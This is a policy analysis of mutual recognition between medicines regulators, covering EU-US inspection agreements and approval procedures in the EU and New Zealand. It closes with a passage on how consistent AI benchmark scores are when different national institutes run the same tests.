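The American experience is longer and fairly discouraging. GAO found that the FDA used European regulators' inspections in other countries in place of its own about 30 times in fiscal 2021 but fewer than five times in fiscal 2023. The FDA said European inspectors were travelling less, so there were fewer reports to use. *Inspections of Establishments*, the FDA's report to Congress for fiscal 2024, lists nine partner inspections in India and three in China. The 2025 report lists none in either country. A regulator that is willing to use foreign reports still depends on other regulators to do the inspections, and the shortage is worst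 in the countries where duplicate trips cost the most.

### How much the two sides use the agreement

The American figures are much better than the European ones. GAO reports that the FDA replaced about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal 2019 with inspections that European regulators did of plants in their own countries. It replaced over 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023. The number dipped between those two years because regulators everywhere were inspecting less. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA said the agreement let it cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019.

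The agreement probably accounts for some of the fall in FDA drug inspections in Germany, but GAO's country figures are not enough to establish how much. The FDA made 69 inspections there in fiscal 2019, the year it recognised the German inspectorates, and 20 in fiscal 2023. That is a fall of 71%, compared with 36% for all foreign countries. In Switzerland, which had no such agreement with the United States until 2023, the number rose from 29 to 37. In Canada, however, FDA inspections fell by more than half without any recognition agreement. The pandemic and a shortage of inspectors were also reducing the numbers during this period.

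Two series of FDA reports give more recent numbers, but their numbers differ. One series goes to Congress, and its latest report is the *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal 2025. The other covers drug quality. Both count partner inspections under the agreements with Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU.

| US fiscal year | Routine partner inspections, reports to Congress | Of these, at plants in the EU | Partner inspections, drug-quality reports | FDA's own inspections in the EU, drugs and devices | FDA's own inspections in China and India, drugs and devices |
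|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 199 | 170 | 190 | 287 | 208 |
| 2024 | 206 | 177 | 198 | 234 | 411 |
| 2025 | 392 | 368 | 61 | 227 | 435 |

The two counts of partner inspections were close in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 one nearly doubled while the other fell by more than two-thirds. The reports to Congress also include animal drugs and more kinds of biological product, but that made a difference of only eight or nine inspections in the earlier years and can hardly explain the 2025 gap of 331. The FDA drew the 2025 figures for Congress from a different tracking system, which may have changed what it counted. The FDA does not explain the gap in its reports. It appears to have used around 200 partner inspections a year in 2023 and 2024, but its use in 2025 is unclear.

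One aim of the annex was to let each side move inspectors from well-supervised factories to riskier ones. The last two columns of the table fit that aim, since FDA inspections fell in the EU and more than doubled in China and India. But FDA inspectors reached only 53 plants in China in fiscal 2023, when travel there was still difficult, so much of the later rise was a return to normal. The figures also include medical devices, which the agreement does not cover. The 227 inspections in the EU in 2025 therefore do not show how often the FDA used its right to inspect as an exception.

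FDA officials told GAO that using European reports had left a larger share of foreign trips going to India and China, and that these trips are longer and harder on inspectors. Travel was already the biggest reason they gave for inspectors leaving the job. A regulator that gives up its easiest foreign visits still needs experienced staff for the difficult ones.

There is no comparable count of inspections that European authorities have avoided because of the agreement. The EMA says that member states will not duplicate the FDA's inspections, but neither its guidance on the agreement nor the inspectors' annual report for 2025 gives a number. EFPIA's survey reports that the agreement has had a positive effect, and that American inspections abroad are decreasing while those by European authorities remain stable at a high level. The survey is weak evidence about European inspections in the United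 States, because it covers only the factories of companies that chose to answer and its European trend combines all foreign countries.

Indirect evidence suggests that European visits to American plants fell. According to Citeline's *FDA Offers New ‘cGMP Declarations’ That Could Fill US Gap*, companies that made medicines in the United States had trouble selling them in other countries once European authorities stopped inspecting their factories and issuing EU certificates for them. The FDA responded by offering its own declarations to foreign regulators. Some European visits may have continued, because European authorities can still inspect American plants as an exception, or when a plant makes vaccines or other products that the agreement does not cover.

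Even less is recorded about refusals and suspensions. The FDA's list of recognised authorities shows no suspensions. None of the FDA, EMA and GAO reports on the agreement's use gives the number of documents that either side has refused under Article 8(2).

The FDA can set aside a European report and inspect the plant itself without declaring the report wrong, so a low number of formal refusals would not prove that each side was satisfied with the other's work. FDA officials told GAO that they may find a report not applicable because the inspection had a different scope, or decide that a risk requires an in-person visit. They may also prefer to inspect a plant themselves when a confidential informant has tipped them off or when the case is likely to end in court.

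## How the EU and the US came to trust each other's inspectors

The FDA accepts an Italian inspection report because it has already judged Italy's inspectorate good enough to recognise. The EU and the United States needed two attempts to reach this arrangement. The first, begun in 1998, stalled while they were still working out how to assess each other. The second produced the agreement now in force, and the FDA finished its assessments for human medicines in July 2019.

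### The 1998 annex and why it stalled

The first annex took effect on December 1, 1998, as one of six in a trade agreement that also covered goods such as telecommunications equipment and recreational boats. Under the *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, the two sides had three years to determine whether their systems for overseeing factories were equivalent. They were supposed to exchange inspection reports, train inspectors together and inspect some plants jointly. A joint committee would then agree on a list of equivalent authorities. The FDA and the European side each had one vote, and decisions had to be unanimous.

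From then on, each side would "normally" endorse the listed authorities' reports, including the inspectors' verdict on whether the plant complied with GMP. An FDA official who received a French report would therefore have had to endorse its conclusion as well as the observations behind it, unless there was a specific problem such as an inconsistency in the report or a defective product on the market.

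The FDA says in its *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) that the two sides never fully implemented this annex. There seems to be no detailed official account of why, but documents from the time show that the assessments had problems from the start. In February 1999, nearly three months into the transition, GAO told Congress in *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) that the FDA had no comprehensive plan for assessing the 15 countries then in the EU. The FDA's timeline had called for a plan by about July 1998, but staff did not start on it until January 1999.

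The FDA had a plan by April, but GAO found in August, in a follow-up letter also titled *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), that the plan still did not explain how FDA staff would apply the annex's roughly 30 criteria. FDA officials acknowledged that they had not decided which features of their own system a foreign system would need to count as equivalent. They intended to let the assessment teams decide as they went along. The FDA expected the work to cost about $10 million and take about 125 staff-years, including the first year of operation. The two sides had not even agreed on a definition of good manufacturing practice. The annex included both an American and a European definition, with a note that the parties would revisit them.

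The consumer group Public Citizen (2000) called the criteria "strikingly vague" in comments to the FDA. One criterion required authorities to have the power to inspect factories. Public Citizen said that most European regulators surely had that power, and that the FDA should ask how many inspections they carried out, how long these lasted and whether similar faults led to similar penalties. It also objected that the committee would decide behind closed doors. Public Citizen opposed the whole idea of equivalence, but its complaint about vagueness matches what GAO had found.

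The FDA may also have lacked the will. In *Reputation and Authority* (2020), Bollyky and Kesselheim argue that the agency's power rests on its reputation for protecting patients, so it avoids arrangements that could damage that reputation. Its officials saw their agency as the world's "gold standard" and tended to regard international work as an extra burden. The European Commission had a duty to promote both trade and safety, but the FDA had no duty to promote trade. It therefore had little to gain from vouching for 15 foreign inspectorates, and it would share the blame if one of them missed a dangerous factory.

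Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) names disagreement over how far to protect companies' confidential information and the FDA's doubts about the competence of all the national authorities as two other obstacles. According to the article, these doubts became critical when ten countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU in 2004. The three-year transition should have ended in December 2001, so enlargement cannot explain why the two sides missed that date, though it may well explain why they didn't try again soon afterwards.

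Neither side formally ended the annex. *Specific Sector Provisions for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* (2015), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, still contained the annex's provisions more than 13 years after the transition should have ended.

### What changed in 2017

The 2017 annex kept the 1998 definition of equivalence almost word for word. It mostly changed who decides, the deadline for deciding, and the consequences of the decision.

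| | 1998 annex | 2017 annex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an authority qualifies | Both sides, unanimously, in a joint committee | Each side alone; it must give reasons if it says no |
| Timing | First list at the end of a three-year transition; other authorities could apply later | One authority at a time, on a dated schedule |
| If the assessments are late | No penalty | The annex could lapse on July 15, 2019 |
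| What the importing side accepts | Normally the whole report, including the verdict on compliance | The factual findings |
| Suspending an authority | Committee discussion first; automatic if 30 days pass without agreement | Either side can suspend at once, in writing and with reasons |
| Inspecting the other side's plants | When the home authority cannot do a requested inspection, or its explanations leave a disagreement unresolved | At any time, as an exception |
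| Time to send an existing report | 60 days | 30 days |
| Vaccines and veterinary medicines | Covered | Left for later decisions |

The change in who decides is smaller than it looks, because the 1998 committee had to be unanimous and so the FDA could already keep any European authority off the list. An authority left off could apply again later. But the committee was to agree on its first list only when the three-year transition ended, so even a strong inspectorate had to wait. The 2017 rules let the FDA recognise each authority as soon as it had finished assessing that authority.

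The rules for suspending an authority changed little between the 1998 and 2017 annexes. Under the 1998 annex, a side that had lost confidence in an authority could already stop accepting its new reports within weeks, even if the other side objected. The rules for reinstatement changed more. In 1998 both sides had to agree, but under the 2017 annex an authority can also return by passing a reassessment.

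The 2017 agreement, which worked where the 1998 one had not, weakened the duty to accept foreign results. The FDA no longer had to endorse anyone else's verdict and could send its own team whenever it thought it necessary. But the duty to carry out the assessments became much stricter. In 1998 the two sides had promised only good-faith efforts, as far as their resources allowed. In 2017 the FDA accepted a schedule with five deadlines, and the EU stood to lose the whole agreement if the FDA missed the last one.

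### What each inspectorate had to show

Appendix 4 of the 2017 annex, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, replaced the roughly 30 criteria with seven. An authority must:

- have the legal power to inspect factories against a GMP standard;
- manage conflicts of interest ethically;
- be able to evaluate risks and reduce them;
- properly oversee the factories in its jurisdiction;
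- have sufficient resources and use them;
- employ trained inspectors who can spot practices that may harm patients;
- have the tools to protect the public from poor-quality medicines.

Apart from their references to factories and medicines, these criteria could apply to almost any inspection or testing body, including an AI institute. They are also no more precise than the ones Public Citizen attacked, since "sufficient resources" could mean almost anything. But the annex also specified what evidence each authority had to submit, which the FDA had still not settled in 1999.

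The most important evidence came from the EU's Joint Audit Programme, in which inspectors from two countries audit the inspectorate of a third. *US and EU Forge Landmark Agreement to Mutually Recognize Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the first audit the FDA observed was of Sweden's inspectorate, by auditors from Britain and Norway. As part of the audit, the auditors watch the national inspectors at work in a factory, so the FDA could see both how a European team inspected a plant and how critical other Europeans were of its work.

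The assessment of each authority then went through these steps:

1. The EU gave the FDA three months' notice of the audit, so that it could send an observer.
2. The EU sent the FDA the final audit report at least 60 days before the authority's file was due.
3. Within 20 days, the FDA returned a checklist of what the file had to contain.
4. The authority had 40 days to submit the file. It included the audit report with any corrective measures, four inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors who wrote them, a signed conflict-of-interest form, the procedures for training inspectors and finalising reports, and a list of the factories under the authority's supervision.
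5. The FDA had the file translated and then had 70 days to decide. It could ask for more information or waive some of the requirements.

If the FDA rejected an authority, it had to explain why in enough detail for the authority to know what to correct. The authority could then ask, through the EU, to be reassessed.

This method took the FDA much less work than the one it had planned in 1999, which was to review each country's laws and procedures and then send its own teams to verify them on site. By 2017 the EU's auditors were doing much of the fieldwork, and the FDA assigned two teams to review the results. The FDA was in effect relying on European audits to decide whether it could rely on European inspections. That is reasonable if the auditors are tough on their colleagues, which the FDA could check to some extent because it had observers at the audits and copies of the documents the auditors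 cited.

The assessment tested whether an inspectorate was well run, but not whether its inspectors would find the same faults as the FDA's. That would have meant sending two teams separately to the same plants and comparing their reports, which the annex did not require. Four reports and one observed inspection are also a small sample for an authority that may oversee hundreds of factories. A reviewer could use them to judge whether the inspectors knew what to look for, but not to estimate how often they missed something.

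Recognition also has to be maintained. The FDA requires each recognised European authority to be audited every five to six years, and it may observe the audit. If six years pass without an audit, the FDA can carry one out itself. The 1998 annex set no interval for audits and included only a general plan to review the quality of reports, hold a few joint inspections and train together.

### Twenty-eight assessments in one direction, one in the other

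The EU had to assess only the FDA, while the FDA had to assess the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU. The EU audited the FDA along the lines of its own Joint Audit Programme, compared American and European rules, and confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to European ones.

The imbalance arose because EU countries share one body of medicines law but each run their own inspectorate. Inspectorates can differ even under the same law, so the FDA had good reason to assess each country. The count of 28 is lower than the actual number of bodies involved, because the annex groups Germany's state-level inspectorates under a single coordinating office and treats Spain's regional authorities similarly.

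Leaving out a weaker member state would have meant unequal treatment of companies within the EU's single market. To prevent this, the 2017 annex required the FDA to assess every member state, and European companies could not stop retesting American medicines until the FDA had recognised all of them. Any one of the 28 authorities, however small, could therefore hold up this benefit for the rest.

While the assessments were under way, the FDA might want to inspect a plant in a country it had not yet recognised. The annex allowed that country to ask a recognised authority from elsewhere in the EU to do the inspection instead. Polish officials, for instance, could have invited Swedish inspectors to visit a Polish plant and send their report to the FDA.

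### The timetable and how the FDA kept to it

The annex could not start operating until the FDA had assessed at least eight authorities. The table compares the deadlines in the annex with the dates of recognition in EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). EMA now lists only seven countries for the first date because it omits the UK, which has since left the EU.

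| Deadline | Assessments due, in total | Authorities recognised, in total | Newly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2017 | 8 | 8 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden, UK |
| March 1, 2018 | 12 | 12 | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania |
| June 1, 2018 | 14 | 14 | Ireland, Lithuania |
| December 1, 2018 | 20 | 20 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Portugal |
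| July 15, 2019 | 28 | 28 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |

The FDA met every deadline with exactly the required number of countries. It recognised the first three groups on the day of each deadline, and Slovakia, the last country, on July 11, 2019, four days before the annex could have lapsed. The schedule was tight, because the two FDA teams would have needed 980 days if they had taken the full 70 days over every file, and there were only 925 days between the due date for the first files and the final deadline.

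Because all 28 authorities passed, it is hard to tell from outside whether the FDA lowered its standards to finish on time. But the annex required the FDA only to complete the assessments, so a negative result would not have ended the annex automatically, although the EU could have ended it over an unresolved dispute. The FDA could also limit what it recognised. Its current list restricts Slovakia to one narrow type of factory, and if that restriction dates from 2019, the FDA met its last deadline without recognising most of the Slovak inspectors' work.

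The work on veterinary medicines went more slowly. The FDA recognised 16 veterinary authorities on May 30, 2023. The 2023 edition of EMA's guide, *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*, forecast that the FDA would finish assessing the other 11 by July 2024. The FDA had recognised nine of them by September 2025, leaving Croatia and Malta, and completed the last assessments on May 29, 2026, almost two years later than forecast.

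### Why the second attempt worked

The simplest explanation is that the FDA would accept another inspector's observations but not their verdict. This fits Bollyky and Kesselheim's description of an agency that guards its reputation. It also fits Abdoo's (2019) description of the deal, written for the FDA, as an agreement to rely on each other's "factual findings".

This explanation has two problems. First, the 1998 annex ran into trouble during the assessments, apparently before anyone had to endorse a foreign report, and neither GAO's letters nor Pharmaceutical Technology's article lists the duty to endorse verdicts as a cause. At most, the prospect of that duty may have made the FDA more cautious. Second, stricter agreements have worked elsewhere. The National Academies committee found that all the other mutual recognition agreements on medicines are based mainly on exchanging GMP certificates,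 which state that a plant complies. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, the EU's agreements with Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland were fully operational by 2017. Accepting verdicts can therefore work, though perhaps not for the FDA.

The 1998 annex did not bind the FDA very tightly either. It already let the FDA refuse a flawed report, contest an authority's status and detain products at the border. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, argue that mutual recognition always comes with conditions, and that governments have to negotiate which differences between their systems they can accept.

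A change in American law is an alternative explanation for the 2017 agreement. In 2012 Congress authorised the FDA to make recognition agreements with foreign authorities that it found capable of inspecting to American requirements. The FDA had signed up to the 1998 annex without this law, so the annex is unlikely to have failed mainly because the FDA lacked legal power. But the law also addressed the dispute over confidentiality. The EMA argued that it allowed the FDA to share trade secrets with foreign regulators. Until then, the FDA had blacked these out of the reports it sent to Europe. According to RAPS (2017), trade secrets were still a major sticking point in February 2017, days before the deal. The law removed an obstacle, but the two sides took almost five more years to reach an agreement.

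The FDA also needed help much more in 2017 than in 1998. Bollyky and Kesselheim report that shipments of all the imported products it regulates, including food, rose from 3.7 million in 1996 to 24 million in 2012. In 2007 and 2008, 19 deaths in the United States were linked to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, from a Chinese plant that the FDA had mistakenly failed to inspect. A senior FDA official told Congress that inspecting every foreign drug plant every two years would cost another $225 million a year. The agency had budgeted $11 million for foreign drug inspections that year. BioPharm International's *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* (2017) counts more than 1,000 registered plants in Europe. Most of them already had a competent inspectorate nearby. This probably best explains why the FDA came back to the idea. Pressure from trade officials explains less,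 because it was present both times. The 2017 revision began as part of talks on a wider transatlantic trade deal, and the American side signed it on January 19, 2017, the day before a new president took office.

Watching the audits gave the FDA evidence it had lacked in the 1990s. It had probably seen about half of the 28 countries' inspectorates when it agreed to the deal. Brennan counted 14 observed audits by March 2017, and Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the FDA planned to observe 12 that year. Bollyky and Kesselheim, however, write that it had observed an audit in all 28 countries before agreeing. The audits it had seen apparently convinced the FDA that the method worked, and it kept the right to reject any authority it had not yet assessed.

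The deadlines were probably the main reason the FDA finished on time. The veterinary assessments are a useful comparison because they used the same criteria, covered the same countries, and took place with the legal change already in force. European companies were again waiting for the FDA to recognise every authority so that they could stop retesting imports. But the clause that allowed the annex to lapse applied only to human medicines. The FDA recognised 20 authorities for human medicines in the 20 months after November 1, 2017, but took three years to recognise the last 11 for veterinary medicines.

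The comparison is imperfect because veterinary medicines may have had a lower priority. Also, in ten of the last 11 countries, a separate authority regulated veterinary medicines, so the FDA could not build on its earlier assessment of the human-medicines authority. But the FDA had not previously assessed any of the 28 human-medicines authorities under this annex either, and it finished those assessments on schedule.

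## Why recognition covers inspections far more often than drug approvals

*Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World With Increased Recognition and Reliance* (Gostin, Wood and Cuff, 2020) counts 14 mutual recognition agreements in place by 2020 among well-resourced and moderately well-resourced medicines regulators. These agreements deal mainly with factories, covering inspection reports, good manufacturing practice (GMP) certificates and certificates for individual batches. A few extend to the laboratories that run safety studies before human trials. Binding recognition of drug approvals is much rarer, and the main example is among EU member states.

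### A finding about a factory and a judgement about a drug

An inspector can tell that a plant is overdue to replace the air filters in its sterile room by comparing what she sees with a written rule. Another trained inspector would usually reach the same conclusion, which does not depend on who will take the medicine. Deciding whether the whole plant complies with GMP takes more judgement, but the inspector is still applying a standard that both countries can share.

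Approving a drug also requires a decision about how much harm is acceptable for how much benefit. Suppose a new blood thinner prevents 20 strokes a year among every 1,000 patients and causes 12 serious bleeds. Two regulators can accept both numbers and still disagree about whether to approve the drug. It does more good than harm only if a bleed is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a stroke (20 divided by 12). A regulator that thinks a bleed is twice as bad would refuse the drug, and one that thinks they are equally bad would approve it. In a country where patients have half the risk of stroke, the drug might prevent only 10 strokes for the same 12 bleeds, and then the second regulator should refuse it too.

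Real decisions involve more effects and less certain numbers, but they have the same structure. The National Academies committee called the final judgement on a drug a sovereign decision that depends on how much risk a society tolerates, although much of the scientific work behind it is nearly identical across regulators. In the example, countries could share the work of estimating the strokes and bleeds, and each could choose its own *w*. Reliance allows this, whereas recognising the approval would mean accepting the foreign regulator's *w* along with its estimates.

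Recognition may also cover inspections more often because accepting a foreign inspection saves a trip to the factory. Drug reviewers can already save much of their work by reading a foreign assessment, without having to accept its conclusion.

### How EU states recognise each other's approvals

The EU's mutual recognition procedure dates from 1995. Since 1998 it has been compulsory for most medicines that one member state has already authorised and that the company wants to sell in others (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015, *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications via the mutual recognition and decentralised procedures in Europe*). Gene therapies, drugs for rare diseases, and new active substances for cancer, HIV or diabetes are excluded and must go through the EMA's central procedure. EU countries therefore make many of the hardest judgements together instead of recognising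 one country's decision.

The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001). Suppose the Netherlands has approved a blood-pressure tablet, and the company now wants to sell it in Ireland, France and Poland. The directive's title on *Placing on the Market* (2007) sets out these steps:

1. The company asks the Netherlands to act as the reference state. Within 90 days, the Dutch regulator writes or updates an assessment report and sends it to the other three countries, along with the approved label and the information for doctors and patients.
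2. Ireland, France and Poland have 90 days to approve these documents. If they all do, each must issue its own authorisation within 30 days.
3. A country can withhold approval only on the ground of a "potential serious risk to public health". If Poland objects, it has to explain its reasons in detail to the company and the other countries.
4. The dispute goes to a coordination group with one representative from each member state. The countries involved have 60 days to agree, and the company can put its case to them.
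5. If they cannot agree, the EMA's scientific committee for human medicines has 60 days to give an opinion. The company can ask it to re-examine that opinion.
6. The European Commission drafts a decision within 15 days of receiving the final opinion, and member states normally have 22 days to comment. Once the Commission has made its final decision, the countries have 30 days to comply.

The coordination group can settle some other matters by majority vote, but a single country that maintains its objection can send this kind of dispute to the EMA. If the company asks, Ireland and France can authorise the tablet in the meantime, subject to the final decision. A negative decision would oblige the Netherlands to revoke the authorisation it has already granted.

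The only ground for objecting is broader than it sounds. The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) requires a significant probability of a serious hazard, such as death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability or a birth defect. Poland cannot object merely because its national policy differs or because it thinks it could improve on the Dutch assessment. But under the guideline, countries must also weigh the risk against the drug's benefits, and weak evidence of efficacy is a valid ground for objecting. Poland can therefore challenge the Dutch judgement itself. The rule mainly excludes minor complaints and makes Poland defend its position, first to the other countries and then to the EMA's scientists.

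### What makes the procedure work

EU countries can recognise each other's drug approvals because they share a body of law and an agency, the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The European Commission reasons that since EU legislation fully harmonises the standards for quality, safety and efficacy, member states should generally be able to recognise each other's authorisations. The EMA runs the coordination group's secretariat, and every member state has a seat on the agency's scientific committee. *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* credits this membership with resolving national scientific differences before the EMA gives its opinion, which the Commission then mostly follows.

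Finally, EU member states have an arbiter. If Poland and the Netherlands still disagree after discussion, the Commission decides, and both must follow its decision. The EU–US agreement on inspections has no such arbiter. A treaty that obliged the FDA and the EMA to recognise each other's approvals would need either an arbiter above both or an exception wide enough to let each refuse.

The EU is now replacing the directive. The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* reports that the European Parliament has given the reform its final approval, and the European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period lasting until 2028. Mutual recognition will probably survive, since the 2023 proposal for the new directive (EU Monitor, *Artikelen bij COM(2023)192*, 2023) kept the procedure, the coordination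 group and the Commission's binding decision.

### How often states object, and how the disputes end

Ebbers and colleagues counted 10,392 completed procedures from 2006 to 2013, and 377 of them (3.6%) led to a dispute in the coordination group. The total includes both mutual recognition and the decentralised procedure, in which no country has yet approved the drug and the reference state drafts an assessment for all the countries involved. Countries can object on the same ground in both procedures.

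The coordination group settled 272 of the 377 disputes (72%), and 239 of those settlements led to an authorisation. The other 105 went to arbitration by the EMA's committee, which supported approval in 68 cases, so objecting countries failed to stop the drug about two-thirds of the time at that stage. Overall, 70 disputes (19%) ended with a refusal or the company withdrawing its application.

Disputes fell from 14.5% of procedures in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Ebbers and colleagues think that regulators and companies learned from experience. Part of the fall probably also reflects the move to the decentralised procedure, where disputes arose in 1.8% of cases, compared with 8.6% under mutual recognition. A reference state may be more willing to change a draft than an authorisation it has already issued. Still, in 2006, more than a decade after mutual recognition began, about one procedure in seven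 led to a dispute, even though member states shared the same law and an agency.

The low rate in later years also leaves out some disagreement. In a survey by the same researchers, companies reported withdrawing the application in some but not all countries in 20 of 208 procedures, though most of these withdrawals had nothing to do with safety, and only 16 of the 58 companies invited replied. A company that expects an objection from one country can avoid it by not applying there, and the dispute figures don't include such cases.

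| Main objection | Disputes, 2006–2013 | Ended without an authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Equivalence to an existing drug | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Benefits and risks | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Quality or manufacturing | 38 | 3 (8%) |
| Regulatory or procedural | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Several kinds at once | 88 | 15 (17%) |

Only 38 disputes were purely about quality, the subject closest to a factory inspection, while 211 were purely clinical. Generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, made up 78% of all procedures. Their manufacturers mainly have to show that the copy delivers the same drug to the body in the same way, which regulators can check against numerical limits. Disputes arose over 3.1% of generics but 10.5% of drugs with a full set of original data. So even within the EU, countries disagreed more often when approval required a fuller judgement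 of benefits and risks.

But objections about benefits and risks blocked a drug far less often than objections about equivalence or study design. This may be because countries can often settle a disagreement over risk by narrowing the drug's approved use or adding a warning, while negotiation cannot fix a failed equivalence study. The figures do not show how often countries did this, because the researchers counted a drug with restricted uses as authorised.

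### What the National Academies committee recommended

The National Academies committee wanted regulators to use each other's work much more. It urged the EU and the United States to start using the clause on inspections in other countries immediately, because it saw no reason to trust an inspectorate less when it works abroad. It also urged them to begin considering a wider agreement that would cover more products and extend beyond GMP. The EU began using the clause only in October 2025, and the agreement still excludes vaccines.

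The committee suggested adding reports on inspections of laboratories, clinical trials and side-effect tracking systems to reliance and recognition arrangements in general. It also suggested adding assessments of preclinical studies and of whether a generic is equivalent to the original. These are the parts of a drug review that most resemble a factory inspection, or at least address a narrow technical question. None of its six recommendations is for the FDA and the EMA to accept each other's approvals. The committee did advise poorer regulators to consider recognising the decisions of trusted authorities, without expecting recognition in return.

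The committee thought that medicines regulators, not trade officials, should lead the design of future agreements. Three of its 12 members did not fully support the wording, because they believed it still left trade negotiators in charge.

The committee called reliance and recognition a "21st-century best regulatory practice", but based this largely on expert opinion. Some arrangements had been running for two decades, yet the committee found too little data on their health effects to draw lessons. One agreement between Australia and New Zealand provides for regular reviews, but these cover trade and the movement of workers. The committee recommended that regulators agree on measures of success when they set up an arrangement. Regulators it interviewed suggested counting the inspections done in higher-risk areas and the plants inspected for the first time. These counts would be useful, but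 they would measure inspectors' work rather than whether fewer patients come to harm.

### Should countries recognise each other's approvals?

Supporters of recognition argue that separate reviews duplicate work and keep patients waiting. The FDA and the EMA reached the same result in more than 90% of 107 decisions on new drugs between 2014 and 2016, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA and EMA convergence shows shared commitment to raising standards*. If two of the world's strongest regulators agree this often, a third will seldom learn much by repeating their reviews.

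But those two agencies agreed after each had done its own review. If every country automatically accepted the first approval, there might be no second review to catch a mistake. Reliance also saves much of the time that automatic recognition would. The UK's faster route for drugs approved abroad has a 60-day limit, so automatic recognition could save those applicants about two months, but the regulator would lose its power to refuse.

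Critics argue that a drug can suit one population and not another. Recognition rules can allow for this. The European Commission's guideline, for example, lets a country raise specific local risks that the reference state's report left out. Many trials also include patients from several countries, so national regulators often review the same evidence. This is a good answer to the critics for most drugs, though a trial in several rich countries may still provide little evidence about patients in a poor one.

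Risk tolerance is a harder problem, because two countries can have similar patients and the same data and still weigh harm differently. The EU shows that sovereign states can accept a common decision, but its member states helped write the law and sit on the committee that interprets it. A country that recognised FDA approvals would have no such influence. Gostin and colleagues argue that countries keep their sovereignty because each government ultimately controls its own approvals. That is true of the choice to join an agreement or leave it later, but it is less convincing for a particular drug that the agreement obliges the country to accept.

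Recognising foreign drug approvals also raises the question of who answers to patients if a drug harms them. The foreign regulator owes them nothing, and their own regulator never reviewed the drug. A parliament can take responsibility for choosing which foreign regulators to trust, and its own regulator can keep the power to withdraw a drug after it goes on sale. Under the 2007 text of the EU directive, for example, a country could suspend a medicine on its own in an emergency while it waited for a joint decision. This division of responsibility is reasonable if the regulator still has people who can spot a problem early, which reliance also depends on.

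### New Zealand stops just short of recognition

New Zealand's governing parties promised in their coalition agreements to make Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator, approve a drug within 30 days once two trusted foreign regulators had approved it. RNZ's *Access to new drugs to speed up if approval given* (2025) reported that Cabinet agreed to a fast route in April 2025. The necessary law took effect that November, according to Buddle Findlay's *Targeted Relief For Medicines Regulation*. The detailed rules came into force on July 3, 2026, according to Medsafe's public consultation page, *Verification Pathway for New Medicine Applications* (2026).

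Newstalk ZB reported that David Seymour, the minister responsible, compared the policy to New Zealand's practice of accepting new cars that meet at least one of several foreign standards. The comparison works better for factory inspections than for drug approvals, because a car either passes or fails a crash test, while a regulator has to decide whether a drug's benefits justify its harms.

The final rules reflect that difference. In its guideline, also titled *Verification Pathway for New Medicine Applications* (2026), Medsafe describes its evaluation as minimal. Staff mainly check that the product is identical in all material respects to the one approved abroad and that it complies with New Zealand law. But the deciding official makes a "sovereign independent decision" and can refuse approval. Gene therapies, medicines made from blood, and new medicines meant only for children or pregnant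 people need a fuller assessment, as does any drug whose benefits and risks depend on local patterns of disease. When the two foreign approvals differ slightly on how doctors should use a drug, Medsafe generally adopts the more restrictive version.

Medsafe also requires both approvals to rest on a full review, so a UK approval through the International Recognition Procedure does not qualify. It accepts EU approvals only if they came through the EMA's centralised procedure, which excludes those that member states grant by recognising one another's decisions. A drug is ineligible if any of Medsafe's seven trusted regulators has rejected it over quality, safety or efficacy, even if two others have approved it.

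The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, complained in a submission that the bill fell short of the automatic approval the coalition had promised. By the definitions in WHO's guidance, the critics are right that the bill's approach is still reliance, though a very light form of it.

Britain has drawn a similar line between products, choosing to recognise the EU's mark on medical devices while still making its own decisions on medicines. In July, the head of the MHRA said the agency was working to make it easier for medicines approved in the UK to gain approval in India and the United States, and vice versa (Krol, 2026, *MHRA aiming for closer medicines regulatory ties with India and United States*). Each country would still make its own decision under such an arrangement.

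## How stable AI test results are when different institutes run them

Governments can recognise each other's factory inspections because they expect a second trained inspector to find much the same faults. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes tried a similar comparison for AI by testing the same model on the same questions and comparing their scores.

### One model, three sets of scores

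The three institutes ran this pilot for a group now known as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, so none had better access than another.

One test, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American, British and Singaporean teams all showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. It scored 94.8% in the British test.

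The teams then shared their code and logs of the model's output, and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer differently, and they set different limits on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model could use. A program that looks for a bare number may miss a correct answer such as "42 apples", and a model that runs out of tokens never reaches its answer. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, slightly more than the two teams' margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points) can explain.

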